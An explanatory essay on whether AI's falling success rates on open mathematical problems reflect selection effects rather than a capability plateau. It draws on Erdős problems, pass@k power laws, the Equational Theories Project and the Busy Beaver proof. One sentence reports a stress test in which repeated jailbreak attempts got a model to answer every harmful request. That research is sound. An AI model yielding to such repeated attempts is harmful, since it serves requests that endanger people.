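# Do open problems get harder as the easy ones are solved, and what does that mean for AI progress?

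## What the low-hanging-fruit argument says

The low-hanging-fruit argument is that early successes are the easy cases, so later ones will come more slowly or require more resources. It comes up wherever people work through a list, such as unsolved questions in mathematics, flaws in a piece of software, or candidate medicines. In 2026 people started applying it to AI too, because AI systems had begun to solve open problems, which are questions that someone has posed and nobody is known to have answered.

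At first the evidence seemed to support the argument. Many of the early AI solutions were to Erdős problems, questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a website of them, which listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones in August, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). In January, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) had estimated that AI tools' true success rate on the open problems was one or two percent. He wrote that the successes were overwhelmingly near the easy end and did not yet suggest that the median Erdős problem was within reach.

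Ten months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge found the proof working with Claude, the company's model (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

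If AI could solve only minor, forgotten problems, it should not have got as far as it did by November. November's results don't make Tao's description of January wrong. The mistake is to infer from "AI is solving the easy ones" that "AI will soon run out of problems it can solve", which Tao did not do.

### Some terms

An AI agent is a model that repeatedly runs programs, reads the results and chooses its next step, without a person directing each move. A compute budget limits how much computing the agent may use, usually measured in dollars or hours. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score different systems under the same conditions.

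Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tested five AI systems on 68 open Erdős problems, which Bloom picked for their interest and apparent difficulty. Each system got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and worked offline with programming tools and a snapshot of 476,000 mathematics papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the others solved none. These success rates mean little without the number of attempts and the budget.

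To score, an agent had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Lean's core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Without such a checker, nobody could say with confidence how many problems AI has solved. Checking a proof in ordinary prose takes experts a lot of work, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* points out, and AI systems can write such proofs much faster than experts can read them. Tao's essay *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) mentions dozens of AI-generated submissions to the Erdős site, many of which no human expert has yet vouched for.

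Lean has its own drawbacks. A model may find a correct argument but fail to translate it, often because the argument relies on standard results that aren't yet in Lean's library, so a Lean-based score can understate mathematical ability. A Lean check also doesn't explain the ideas in a proof. Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of code. The day after its release, the maintainers of Lean and its library certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) that the code proves the right statement and that the proof is valid. They look forward to mathematicians explaining the ideas in it.

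### Four claims in one phrase

People who say that AI is "picking the low-hanging fruit" may mean any of four things, and often slide from one to the next:

1. Solvers reach the easiest problems first.
2. The problems that remain are therefore harder on average.
3. Progress will therefore slow.
4. AI capability is therefore levelling off.

Each of the three "therefores" needs support, and even the opening claim depends on how solvers spread their effort. If a solver puts the same effort into every problem on a list, it will tend to solve the easy ones first, more or less by definition. An AI run that tries every problem in a database comes close to this. Human mathematicians instead choose problems that interest them, that colleagues care about and that suit their training, so they leave easy problems unsolved for decades while they work on hard ones. As Adamczewski and Bloom note, many of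 the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and could be solved with straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, explained why easy problems stay unsolved in an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Trying even the first dumb idea on an idle question takes a busy mathematician a few days, and there is always something more exciting to do. With AI, that first try takes very little effort. Many neglected easy problems can then be solved at once, and the number solved reflects how many had been neglected as well as the solver's ability.

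Problems are not solved strictly in order from easiest to hardest. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous Erdős problem about points in the plane, while hundreds of lesser-known problems on Bloom's site stayed open.

The claim that the remaining problems are harder on average is the safest of the inferences. It can be true without any problem changing, because the easy ones have left the pool, the fixed set of problems that a campaign attempts. But it assumes that the pool stays fixed and that there is no unlocking, the effect in which solving one problem makes others easier. The unit distance result is an example of unlocking. Within days, Quanta Magazine reports, mathematicians used related techniques on other important problems, and a group of four that included Bloom went on to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture.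 If unlocking is common enough, the average difficulty of the remaining problems can fall as the list gets shorter. Whether it is that common is an empirical question that one example does not settle.

The argument that harder problems mean slower progress assumes that the solver's ability and effort will not grow enough to compensate. Between January and November, both grew a lot. The January successes came largely from hobbyists and students using publicly available chatbots. Tao observed at the time that the fully autonomous solutions were short and mostly followed a standard technique, while more difficult or novel ones needed human involvement. According to press coverage gathered in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), an expert produced the Riemann proof by guiding internal Claude models through months of repeated work. An extrapolation from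 January to November would have assumed no change in the model, the user's expertise or the amount of effort, but the Riemann proof involved a better model, a specialist and far more effort.

Supply matters here as well, and it can cut in an unexpected direction. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in September, Tao described good open problems as "being mined in a non-renewable fashion" and warned that they might become scarce. Suppose that happens. Progress, counted in good problems solved, would slow down, and the reason would be that the solvers had become too strong for the stock of questions. That is nearly the opposite of what most people have in mind when they talk about low-hanging fruit. (It also matters what one counts. A month that yields the Riemann hypothesis and nothing else is a slow month by number of problems.)

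The weakest step in the argument is the last one, which concludes that AI capability is levelling off. This step uses the success rate to measure capability, which works only if the problems stay the same. If a model that never changes works through a list of problems, its success rate will fall as the easy ones are solved. A slowly improving model's success rate could fall in the same way.

Two sets of results from 2026 show how misleading success rates on open problems can be as a measure of AI progress. The First Proof project gave four AI systems ten research-level problems whose solutions the contributors knew but had never posted online. According to Tao's essay, the systems used models that were public by 28 May, and seven of the ten problems got at least one passing grade from expert referees. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, then scored 3% on FrontierMath Erdős. The two tests differed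 too much for the lower score to show that AI had got worse at mathematics. First Proof accepted proofs in prose and counted a problem as solved if any of the four systems solved it, which explains some of the gap. Bloom had also looked for the hardest and most interesting Erdős problems that were still open after both AI and people had tried the list.

### Difficulty depends on the solver

How hard a problem is depends partly on who is trying to solve it. Litt says some mathematicians who are far better than he is overall probably could not prove his theorems in the same amount of time, because they approach mathematics differently. He suggests thinking of an AI model as one more mathematician, quite good at certain problems and quite bad at others.

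Erdős Problem 1196 asks about collections of whole numbers in which none divides another. People who had tried it reportedly began by rephrasing it in terms of probability theory. OpenAI's GPT model kept to the problem's original terms and solved it, according to Nature. The problem may have been hard mainly for people who began with the usual rephrasing.

Even the same model's success can depend on its prompt. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two of the most successful hobbyists on Bloom's site, found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was open, but did better when they led it to treat the problem as easier than it was. "What AI can solve" is therefore shorthand for what a given model can solve with given instructions, tools, budget and human help.

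Nobody has a good account of which problems suit which solver. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) noted in August that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved were conjectures it disproved by finding a counterexample. He did not claim to have a precise classification that fitted the cases, and he expected his remarks to date quickly. They did, because the Riemann result in November was a proof.

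If difficulty is relative, people should judge how hard a problem is before they know whether AI can solve it. Freedman (2026), in *Mathematicians*, advises colleagues to push AI systems until they get stuck, and remarks that if the systems solve a problem alone, "it means it was not hard enough." This is sensible advice on what to work on, but it is useless as a measure of difficulty because it makes "AI solves only easy problems" true whatever AI solves. Litt said that the best way to judge a problem's difficulty is often to look at the finished proof, but that with AI this invites people to move the goalposts, because the proof looks easy once the model has found it. Bloom's selection of the 68 problems was, as he says, "a very personal and subjective judgement", but he made it before seeing the results.

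People who judge a problem's difficulty in advance usually go by its age, its fame or the human effort that has gone into it. Age is the least reliable of these signs, because a problem can stay open for 50 years without anyone working on it seriously. Tao thinks this is the more likely explanation for many Erdős problems, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Some Erdős problems thought to be open had already been resolved. Barreto posted an AI proof for Problem 333 on Christmas morning 2025, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had published a resolution in 1977.

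Fame is a better measure of difficulty, because more people try to solve famous problems. But fame also depends on how important or appealing a problem is. Erdős offered prize money for some of his problems, and the amounts reflected his view of their importance or difficulty, which we can't separate.

Documented human effort is the best sign of the three, but it can still mislead. Mathematicians generally believed the unit distance conjecture, which turned out to be false. Years spent trying to prove a false statement are weak evidence of how hard it is to refute. Adamczewski and Bloom add that even a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.

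The Riemann hypothesis was hard by any measure available beforehand, so it does not look like a case of that kind. Mathematicians had made serious attempts at it for more than 150 years, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, in coverage that Torres summarises, described the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

### Plateau or long tail

Suppose one solver has tried the problems in the pool and, after an early rush, new solutions have become rare. We can interpret this slowdown in two ways.

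On one reading, the solver has reached a plateau, where more effort by the same solver yields nothing further because the remaining problems are either beyond it or unsolvable. A conjecture can be unsolvable because it is independent of the axioms that Lean uses, so neither it nor its negation can be proved in Lean. Other benchmarks ask for a concrete object, such as a graph or an algorithm, that may not exist. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the people who run one of these benchmarks, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, estimate that 10–40% of its problems are unsolvable for this reason.

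On the other reading, the solver is in a long tail, where more effort keeps producing solutions but each one takes more effort than the last. Litt had something like this in mind when he guessed, early in 2026, that the models available then could settle some mildly interesting conjectures if given perhaps a million attempts. He imagined the model trying more and more things as the computing went on, without its ideas getting better.

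A long tail and a plateau can look identical after a single pass. A solver that fails on 66 of 68 problems at $300 each might solve ten more at $3,000 each, or none at any price. In a long tail, whoever is paying can decide whether the next solution is worth its price, but on a plateau the only sensible course is to stop and wait for a better solver, which may come soon. Both terms describe one solver working on one pool of problems, so a plateau for the chatbots of January would not have stopped the models that Alpöge used in November.

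## Why the success rate falls when no problem gets harder

The selection effect is the fall in an unchanging solver's success rate as the easy problems are solved and removed from the pool. A few lines of algebra prove that it must happen and give its size.

### The model

Each problem i has a solve probability pᵢ, the chance that this solver solves it in one attempt on a given budget. We assume for now that attempts are independent, so a failure doesn't change the odds of the next attempt. The chance that problem i is still unsolved after n attempts is then (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. After n attempts at each problem, the expected share of the pool still unsolved is the average of (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all the problems.

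In each round the solver makes one attempt at every problem it has not yet solved. Its expected success rate is the average p of those problems; call it h. A problem with solve probability p stays in the pool with chance 1 − p, so it counts in the next round's average with weight 1 − p. The next success rate is therefore the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of 1 − p. That comes to (h − m)/(1 − h), where m is the average of p². Subtracting this from h gives

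drop in success rate = (m − h²)/(1 − h).

The quantity m − h² is the variance of the solve probabilities, a standard measure of how widely they spread. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all the remaining problems have the same p. So the expected success rate must fall whenever the solve probabilities differ. (In a pool of a few dozen problems, luck can still push one round above the round before.)

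An example pool of 100 problems has 20 easy ones with p = 0.5, 30 medium ones with p = 0.05 and 50 hard ones with p = 0.001. The "left" columns show the expected number of unsolved problems at the start of each round.

| Round | Easy left | Middling left | Hard left | Expected solutions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 11.6 | 11.6% |
| 2 | 10 | 28.5 | 50.0 | 6.5 | 7.3% |
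| 3 | 5 | 27.1 | 49.9 | 3.9 | 4.8% |
| 11 | 0.02 | 18.0 | 49.5 | 0.96 | 1.4% |
| 51 | 0 | 2.3 | 47.6 | 0.16 | 0.3% |
| 101 | 0 | 0.2 | 45.2 | 0.05 | 0.1% |

After ten rounds, the success rate has fallen to about an eighth of its initial value, even though the solver's ability hasn't changed.

Now suppose a better model takes over after round ten. It raises p to 0.05 for the hard problems and does no better on the rest. The next round solves about 5% of the remaining problems, up from 1.4%. The rate then stays near 5% because almost all the remaining problems now have the same p, leaving little variance to lower it. Nobody could have forecast this from the first ten rounds, in which the old solver would have solved an average of 0.5 hard problems in total.

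Comparing two solvers by their late success rates can even rank them in the wrong order. For example, a stronger solver might have p = 0.9 on the easy problems, 0.2 on the middling ones and, like the weaker solver, 0.001 on the hard ones. It would solve 24% of the pool in round 1, against the weaker solver's 11.6%. By round 21, its success rate would be 0.2% and the weaker solver's would be 1.0%. The stronger solver is at least as good on every problem, but its rate is lower by then because almost all the problems it has left are hard.

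### The same effect in machines and oil fields

Statisticians knew about this effect long before anyone ran language models. A failure rate is the share of machines still running that break down in the next period, and the same mathematics applies to the share of unsolved problems that get solved. In 1963, Frank Proschan combined groups of items that each had a constant failure rate, and the failure rate of the mixture fell over time. Mi (1998) gives the reason in *A new explanation of decreasing failure rate of a mixture of exponentials*: durable items make up a growing proportion of the survivors. The result also holds when time is counted in whole steps, such as rounds of attempts. Langberg, León and colleagues proved in *Extreme Points of the Class of Discrete Decreasing Failure Rate Life Distributions* that a mixture of discrete lifetime distributions with falling failure rates always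 has a falling failure rate too.

Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, collected cases where people had misread such a fall. Over the preceding century, finding a given amount of oil had taken more and more drilling. The biggest and easiest fields tend to be found first, so the increase doesn't mean geologists had become less competent. Vaupel and Yashin add that even if geologists were steadily becoming more expert, the selection effect could outpace their learning.

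Selection can hide a solver's improvement. If the solver in the three-group pool improves by 5% a round on every problem, each solve probability is 63% higher after ten rounds, but the success rate still falls from 11.6% to 2.1%. Vaupel and Yashin, in *The Deviant Dynamics*, describe the same effect in human ageing, where an individual's risk of death rises faster than the death rate of the group.

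### How exponentials add up to a power law

No problem in the example pool has a solve probability below 0.001, so the success rate eventually levels off at 0.1%. The long-run behaviour is different if the solve probabilities reach down towards zero.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) begins with a puzzle from earlier research, in which language models attempted each problem in a set up to 10,000 times and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt at a problem has probability p of succeeding, every extra attempt multiplies the chance that they all fail by 1 − p, so that chance should shrink exponentially. Across the whole set, however, the share of problems left unsolved shrank much more slowly, following a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in attempts divided the share by the same number.

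When Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the problems one by one, each followed its own exponential, and the power law appeared only in the average. In the simplest case, the problems' solve probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that a problem is still unsolved after n attempts, is then exactly 1/(n + 1), so a tenth of the problems remain after 9 attempts and a hundredth after 99.

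In general, after n attempts the solver has solved nearly all the problems whose solve probability p is well above 1/n, and almost none of those with p well below it. So the unsolved share is roughly the share of the pool with p below 1/n. If the share of problems with p below x shrinks like xᵇ as x approaches zero, the unsolved share shrinks like 1/nᵇ. Schaeffer and colleagues proved this and, under mild conditions, the converse, that the unsolved share follows a power law only if the distribution of p follows one near zero.

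Under such a law, the success rate in round n is about b/n, so one solution takes about n/b attempts, a number that grows in proportion to the rounds already run. Bay and Yearick (2026) note in *When More Sampling Hurts* that halving the unsolved share requires multiplying the number of attempts by 2 to the power 1/b. That is about 6.5 times as many attempts when b = 0.37, and nearly 40 times as many when b = 0.19.

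Those two values come from Schaeffer and colleagues, who fitted the curve to results for Pythia, a family of small language models, on 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. The exponent rose from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. They fitted the negative logarithm of the share solved, which is close to the unsolved share once most problems are solved. On the fitted curves, with 10,000 attempts per problem, the smallest model would solve about a quarter of the problems and the largest almost nine-tenths.

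The larger models therefore gained more from each extra attempt, as well as starting from a higher success rate. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) derives this pattern in a simplified mathematical model of training. In the model, more training data raises the exponent up to a limit set by how difficulty is distributed in the task. Levi's rule is to spend the budget on training until the exponent is near that limit, then on repeated attempts. Levi tested the idea on simulations, image labels and school mathematics, so it is unknown whether open research problems have such a limit.

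The power law does not always hold. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested attempts to trick AI systems into answering harmful requests, one model, Llama 3 8B, answered every request within the allowed number of tries. There was therefore no build-up of near-impossible cases, and the failures disappeared faster than any power law. Any finite list of problems also has a smallest solve probability above zero, and once n is well past 1 divided by that probability, the decline becomes exponential again. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that power laws usually hold only for large numbers of attempts, so a line fitted to the first few dozen can have the wrong slope.

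They propose fitting a beta distribution to the solve probabilities instead, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The success rate after n rounds is then α/(α + β + n), and the distribution's power-law exponent is α. This gave better forecasts than older methods on their data, but the accuracy of the forecasts depends on how well a beta distribution matches the true solve probabilities.

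Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show how much depends on that assumption. They constructed two pools of problems that produce exactly the same pattern of successes over 64 attempts per problem. With further attempts, the unsolved share keeps shrinking as a power law in one pool but eventually shrinks exponentially in the other. Only more attempts per problem can reveal the difference, however many problems of the same kind are added. Singh and Singh then used real language model results to examine how well 16 attempts per problem predict failure after 1,000. The prediction was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and by a factor of more than 2,600 in the worst.

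They also show that if a share u of the pool remains after n attempts at each problem, the share remaining after k attempts, where k is larger than n, must lie between u^(k/n) and u. The lower limit applies when every problem has the same p, and the upper one when every remaining problem is impossible for the solver. In the three-group pool, 88% remains after one round, so between 29% and 88% must remain after ten. The actual share is 67%.

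### Attempts that depend on each other

So far, each attempt has been independent of the others, but in practice the attempts in a session may share a bad starting idea. Bay and Yearick use a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti to show that, if the order of the attempts doesn't matter, such linked attempts behave as if each session had its own hidden solve probability, drawn at random, and the attempts within it were independent. This has the same effect as extra spread in p, so even a single problem can look as if it is getting harder.

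Suppose a solver finds a good approach in one session in five. Each attempt in that session has a 50% chance of success, and attempts in the other four have none, so the average success rate is 10%. Ten attempts succeed at least once 65% of the time if each is made in a separate session, but only 20% of the time if all ten are made in the same session.

Bay and Yearick measured this link in a small Llama model that attempted each of 500 MATH problems 256 times per session, over five sessions. They found a correlation of 0.0007, which is almost zero. Differences between problems mattered far more, with a correlation of about 0.4. So with a fixed model and prompt, nearly all of the slowdown comes from some problems being harder than others. This result may not apply to agents that work for days and pass notes from one attempt to the next.

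Such notes can also help. The model of Kazdan and colleagues leaves out attempts that learn from earlier ones, for example when an AI system runs its code, reads the error message and tries again. If such learning raises the solve probabilities, it counteracts the selection effect, and the formula for the drop gives the increase needed to cancel it. To keep its success rate level, the solver in the example would have to gain 4.2 percentage points on the average remaining problem after round 1, but only about 0.05 points after round 11. Learning that is far too slow to have a visible effect early in a campaign can therefore be enough to stop the decline later.

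### Unlocking

Unlocking also raises solve probabilities, but through results from other people or other runs. Vaupel and Yashin analyse a model of illness that fits unlocking well. People start out healthy, with a low death rate, and move at a constant rate into a frail state with a high death rate. In the long run, the group's death rate settles at the healthy death rate plus the rate of becoming frail. It doesn't depend on the death rate in the frail state, as long as that rate is high enough.

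For open problems, the equivalent of "frail" is "unlocked", meaning that a hard problem has become easy because somebody solved a related one. If 2% of the remaining hard problems in the example are unlocked in every round, the success rate settles at about 2.1% instead of 0.1%. Raising the solver's chances on the easy problems from 0.5 to 0.9 would not change that figure, because the solver already solves them much faster than new ones appear. The supply of new ideas limits progress. In real research, unlocking probably comes in bursts, as it did after the unit distance result, rather than at a constant rate, and it may stop.

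*MOOSE-Star* (2026) describes a similar effect within a single problem. Its AI system for scientific discovery first retrieves a key idea, then makes repeated attempts using it. Plain repeated sampling stalled on many cases even with many samples, and finding the idea first made many of those cases easier. This is weaker than full unlocking, because no solved problem helped with another.

### Choosing which problems to try

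Another assumption of the model is that every unsolved problem gets equal effort. Suppose instead that the solver can tell which problems are promising and works on each one until it is solved. In the example pool, it needs about 40 attempts to solve the 20 easy problems and about 600 to solve the 30 middling ones, which makes 50 solutions in about 640 attempts. Ten rounds of equal effort take about 780 attempts and produce only 32 or 33 solutions.

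The tradeoff is a much more abrupt slowdown. The success rate per attempt starts at 50%, then drops suddenly to 5% and later to 0.1%. After the last drop, an observer could easily think progress had stopped, although the next solution would still come after about 1,000 attempts. Real solvers guess imperfectly, which would make the drops more gradual.

Giving extra attempts to the hardest problems lowers the share of attempts that succeed, even if the model doesn't change. Kazdan and colleagues do this because those problems are the most informative about how a model will do with a very large budget. If a campaign shifts its effort along the way, its success rate is hard to interpret unless the report also states how many attempts each problem received.

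### New problems entering the pool

A pool can also grow. Suppose ten new problems arrive after every round of the example, in the original proportions: two easy, three middling and five hard. By round 101 the solver is solving about 5.5 problems a round, compared with about one every 18 rounds if no problems were added. Yet its success rate is only 0.9%, because hard problems arrive much faster than it can solve them and the pool has grown to almost 600 problems.

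After thousands of rounds like this, the solver would be solving ten problems a round, as many as arrive. Its success rate would be only 0.2%, because the pool would hold about 5,000 problems, nearly all of them hard. That rate would make it look as if the solver had almost stopped making progress, even though it was solving as many problems as the supply allowed.

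## Earlier campaigns: problem lists, equational laws and the Busy Beaver

The solver in the example pool never changed and gave every problem equal effort. People who work on open problems learn from each other, lose interest and recruit newcomers, so their success rates reflect several effects. Their records still show how quickly some well-known lists have shrunk, and for two campaigns they continue to the last few cases.

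### Problem lists

Since 2018 the mathematician Ben Green has circulated a list of 100 open problems in number theory, combinatorics and neighbouring fields. Thirteen of them have resolutions dated from 2019 to 2025, which is just under two a year, at a steady pace. (AI systems have since helped to settle one more and half of another.)

The steady pace is only weak evidence against the low-hanging-fruit argument. In the example pool, solving about the same share of the problems as in Green's list cut the success rate by more than a third. A drop of that size could easily go unnoticed in Green's list, where even a halving would be hard to detect. If the rate had halved midway through the seven years, we would expect about nine solutions in the first half and four in the second, but a constant rate would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

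The record of the Open Problems Project, a list of 78 questions in computational geometry, fits the argument better. Researchers had resolved 13 of them by 2010 and have resolved only four since, in 2015, 2019, 2023 and 2024. But we don't know when each problem joined the list, so we can't work out what share of the available problems was resolved each year. We also don't know how many people were still trying, and the record would look the same if researchers had moved on to other questions.

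The most famous lists are too short to show a trend. David Hilbert presented 23 problems in 1900, Stephen Smale 18 in 1998, and the Clay Mathematics Institute its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. By August 2026, mathematicians had resolved five of Smale's problems and one of the Millennium problems. Hilbert's list, split into 28 parts, had 12 dated resolutions, the last in 1998. Another nine parts were so vague or disputed that it was unclear whether to count them. The Riemann hypothesis is on all three lists, so its proof in November changed all three records and raised the Millennium count from one to two.

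### How long conjectures wait

Waiting times are another way to look for the selection effect. If the conjectures that remain open are the harder ones, a century-old conjecture should be less likely to be resolved next year than a new one.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, collected 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 settled and 84 still open. The simplest model that fitted gave every conjecture a 1% chance of resolution each year, whatever its age, for an average wait of 100 years. If that model is right, old conjectures are no harder than new ones. However, three other families of curves, in which the yearly chance varies with age, fitted about as well.

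The main difficulty is growth. The number of new conjectures rose by about 2% a year, close to the growth of the world's population, which Hisano and Sornette use as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. A conjecture that waited a long time for its proof must come from an earlier period, when people posed fewer of them. If f(τ) is the true distribution of waiting times, the number of proofs on record after a wait of τ years is therefore proportional to

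e^(−0.02τ) × f(τ).

The first factor is 0.14 for a wait of 100 years, so century-long waits are about seven times rarer in the record, relative to very short ones, than they would be if people had always posed conjectures at the same rate. If a large group of very hard conjectures existed, this effect would hide most of it.

More mathematicians can also mean more attempts. At 1.8% a year, the profession grows sixfold in a century. Over that time, a conjecture's chance of being solved could stay at 1% a year while the chance per mathematician fell to a sixth. This assumes that the conjecture keeps its share of the profession's attention. It may not, because the number of competing conjectures grew about as fast as the profession.

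The data also leave out many of the easy conjectures. A conjecture usually needs time to become famous enough for a Wikipedia list, so Hisano and Sornette suspect that the data are missing many that were proved within a few years or decades.

They nevertheless put the chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024 at 41%. (P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) A constant 1% chance per year does give 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But by 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 of those years, and the same rate gives only 11% for the remaining 12. Nobody settled it by 2024, which fits either figure.

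### Twenty-two million implications

We can see a whole tail only in a campaign that is finished or nearly finished. Terence Tao launched one on 25 September 2024, and *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 50 contributors carried it out.

The project studied magmas, which are sets with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements to give an element of the same set. A law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x. There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times. For every ordered pair of different laws, the contributors asked whether a magma that obeys the first must also obey the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. To prove a "yes", someone has to derive the second law from the first, and to prove a "no", someone has to show that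 a magma exists that obeys the first but breaks the second. The contributors checked all their proofs in Lean.

About 8.2 million of the implications are true, and these were the easy part. A program that rewrote equations in simple ways proved about 15,000 of them directly. Chaining those together (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C) gave about four million more. Automated theorem provers, programs that search for derivations, filled in the rest. In the end, 10,657 direct proofs were enough to cover all 8.2 million. The true implications all had formal proofs by day 9, according to *Equational Theories Project*, a slide presentation by two of the contributors (Weber and Tsyrklevich, 2025).

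The other 13.9 million implications are false. Most of these also fell quickly, to brute force. A magma with a few elements is just a small multiplication table, and a program tried all 4.3 billion tables with two to four elements. It took 165 hours of processor time. Just 524 of the tables refuted 13,632,566 implications, an average of 26,000 each. (Bolan and colleagues give this as 96.3% of the false implications, but their own totals work out at 98.4%.)

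Brute force then became impractical. There are about 3 × 10¹⁷ tables with five elements, roughly 70 million times as many as the program had tried. Random samples of them refuted little, because a random table obeys few laws.

The contributors made progress on the remaining 223,000 or so implications by looking for magmas with more structure. In a linear magma, x ◇ y = ax + by for fixed a and b, so a program only has to search for two numbers instead of a whole table. In a greedy construction, the contributors built an infinite table one entry at a time, following rules that ensured they could always add the next entry without breaking the first law. Other methods enlarged a known magma or changed a few of its entries. Each method settled many implications, but about two dozen refutations needed their own delicate constructions.

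By then, each idea settled far fewer implications. The project's Zulip Chat Archive has a working list of the leftover equations and the number of implications each would settle. Pace Nielsen's analysis of equation 1722 settled ten and his analysis of equation 1518 settled eight. Tao's analysis of equation 3342 settled another eight.

#### Effort or ideas?

For equation 1518, a little mathematics replaced a huge amount of computing. The task was to find a magma that obeys law 1518 and breaks law 47. Given only the two laws, a search program took 2.5 minutes to rule out every magma with ten elements, and it hadn't finished with eleven after seven hours. If the time had kept growing by the same factor with each added element, ruling out fourteen would have taken more than 3,000 years. The contributors instead used theory to construct a suitable magma with 232 elements.

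Later they noticed some simple consequences of law 1518 that hold in every finite magma. With one of these added to its instructions, the program ruled out magmas of eleven elements in under five minutes. Adding another cut the time to less than a second. A few more observations made it feasible to search magmas of fifteen elements, the size of the smallest one that works.

So the program could have continued on its own in principle, but only with more resources than anyone would have given it. In the terms used earlier, this was a long tail that looked like a plateau to anyone with realistic resources. It also shows how hard it is to judge afterwards whether a case needed an idea, since with the right hints an ordinary computation could solve the problem on which the search had failed.

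The hardest refutation, that law 1729 does not imply law 817, took several months to find and formalise, and its Lean proof has just over 4,000 lines. It relied partly on combining many of the earlier constructions, so the earlier solutions had probably made it easier.

The calendar shows where the time went:

| Day | Progress |
|---|---|
| 9 | Formal proofs of all true implications |
| 57 | Informal arguments for all refutations |
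| 111 | Three refutations still awaiting a formal proof |
| 201 | Everything formally proved |

Contributors therefore spent almost three-quarters of the campaign turning the last arguments into formal Lean proofs, after they believed they knew every answer. Measuring by time overstates how much of the labour this took, since a few people working on three proofs do less in a month than fifty people do at the start. But a chart of formally proved results would have made it look as if discovery had slowed severely, when the slowdown was in checking the proofs.

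In a second version of the project, which considered only finite magmas, one question stayed open, along with its equivalent mirror image. It was whether law 677 implies law 255. The contributors think it does not, but most of their methods cannot produce the finite counterexample needed to prove this. The greedy construction gives a counterexample, but it is infinite.

More searching might still find a finite counterexample. For one special type of magma that obeys law 677, a program took 39 seconds to rule out counterexamples with 15 elements and 38 minutes to rule out those with 19, so each extra element nearly tripled the time. A long enough search will find a counterexample with 22 elements if one exists, but no search will find any if the implication is true.

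### The fifth Busy Beaver value

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an endless tape of cells. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell, then follows a table of rules to write a symbol there, move one cell left or right and enter one of a fixed number of states. Some machines eventually halt, and others run forever.

The fifth Busy Beaver value, S(5), is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with five states and two symbols can take before halting when started on a blank tape. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this is the maximum requires showing that every other such machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. No single program can decide whether a Turing machine of arbitrary size will halt. In 1990 the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the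 value of S(5).

An online group called bbchallenge, most of whose members have no academic position, proved it in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which is written in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. There are 16.7 trillion possible rule tables, but many differ only in the names of the states or in rules that the machine never uses. Removing these duplicates leaves 181,385,789 machines.

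The group then wrote deciders. A decider is a program that examines a machine and reports that it halts, that it never halts, or that the decider can't tell. The proof passes the unresolved machines from one decider to the next, in roughly this order:

| Method | Machines settled | Machines left |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeating loop | 175,373,810 | 6,011,979 |
| Track which short stretches of tape can occur | 6,005,142 | 6,837 |
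| Group repeated blocks of symbols | 6,577 | 260 |
| Check a certificate based on a finite automaton | 23 | 237 |
| Check a certificate based on a weighted automaton | 17 | 220 |
| Run the machine until it halts | 183 | 37 |
| Prove the case individually | 13 | 24 |
| Convert to a machine already settled | 24 | 0 |

A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it. Here it describes a set of tape contents that the Turing machine can never leave and that contains no halting position. A weighted automaton also keeps a running total, so it can describe more complicated sets.

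Each of the first three methods settled more than 96% of the machines that reached it. That differs from the example pool, where the success rate fell after every round, because each decider here is in effect a new solver. (The order is also a choice: the group put its cheap, general methods first.)

#### More effort from the same method

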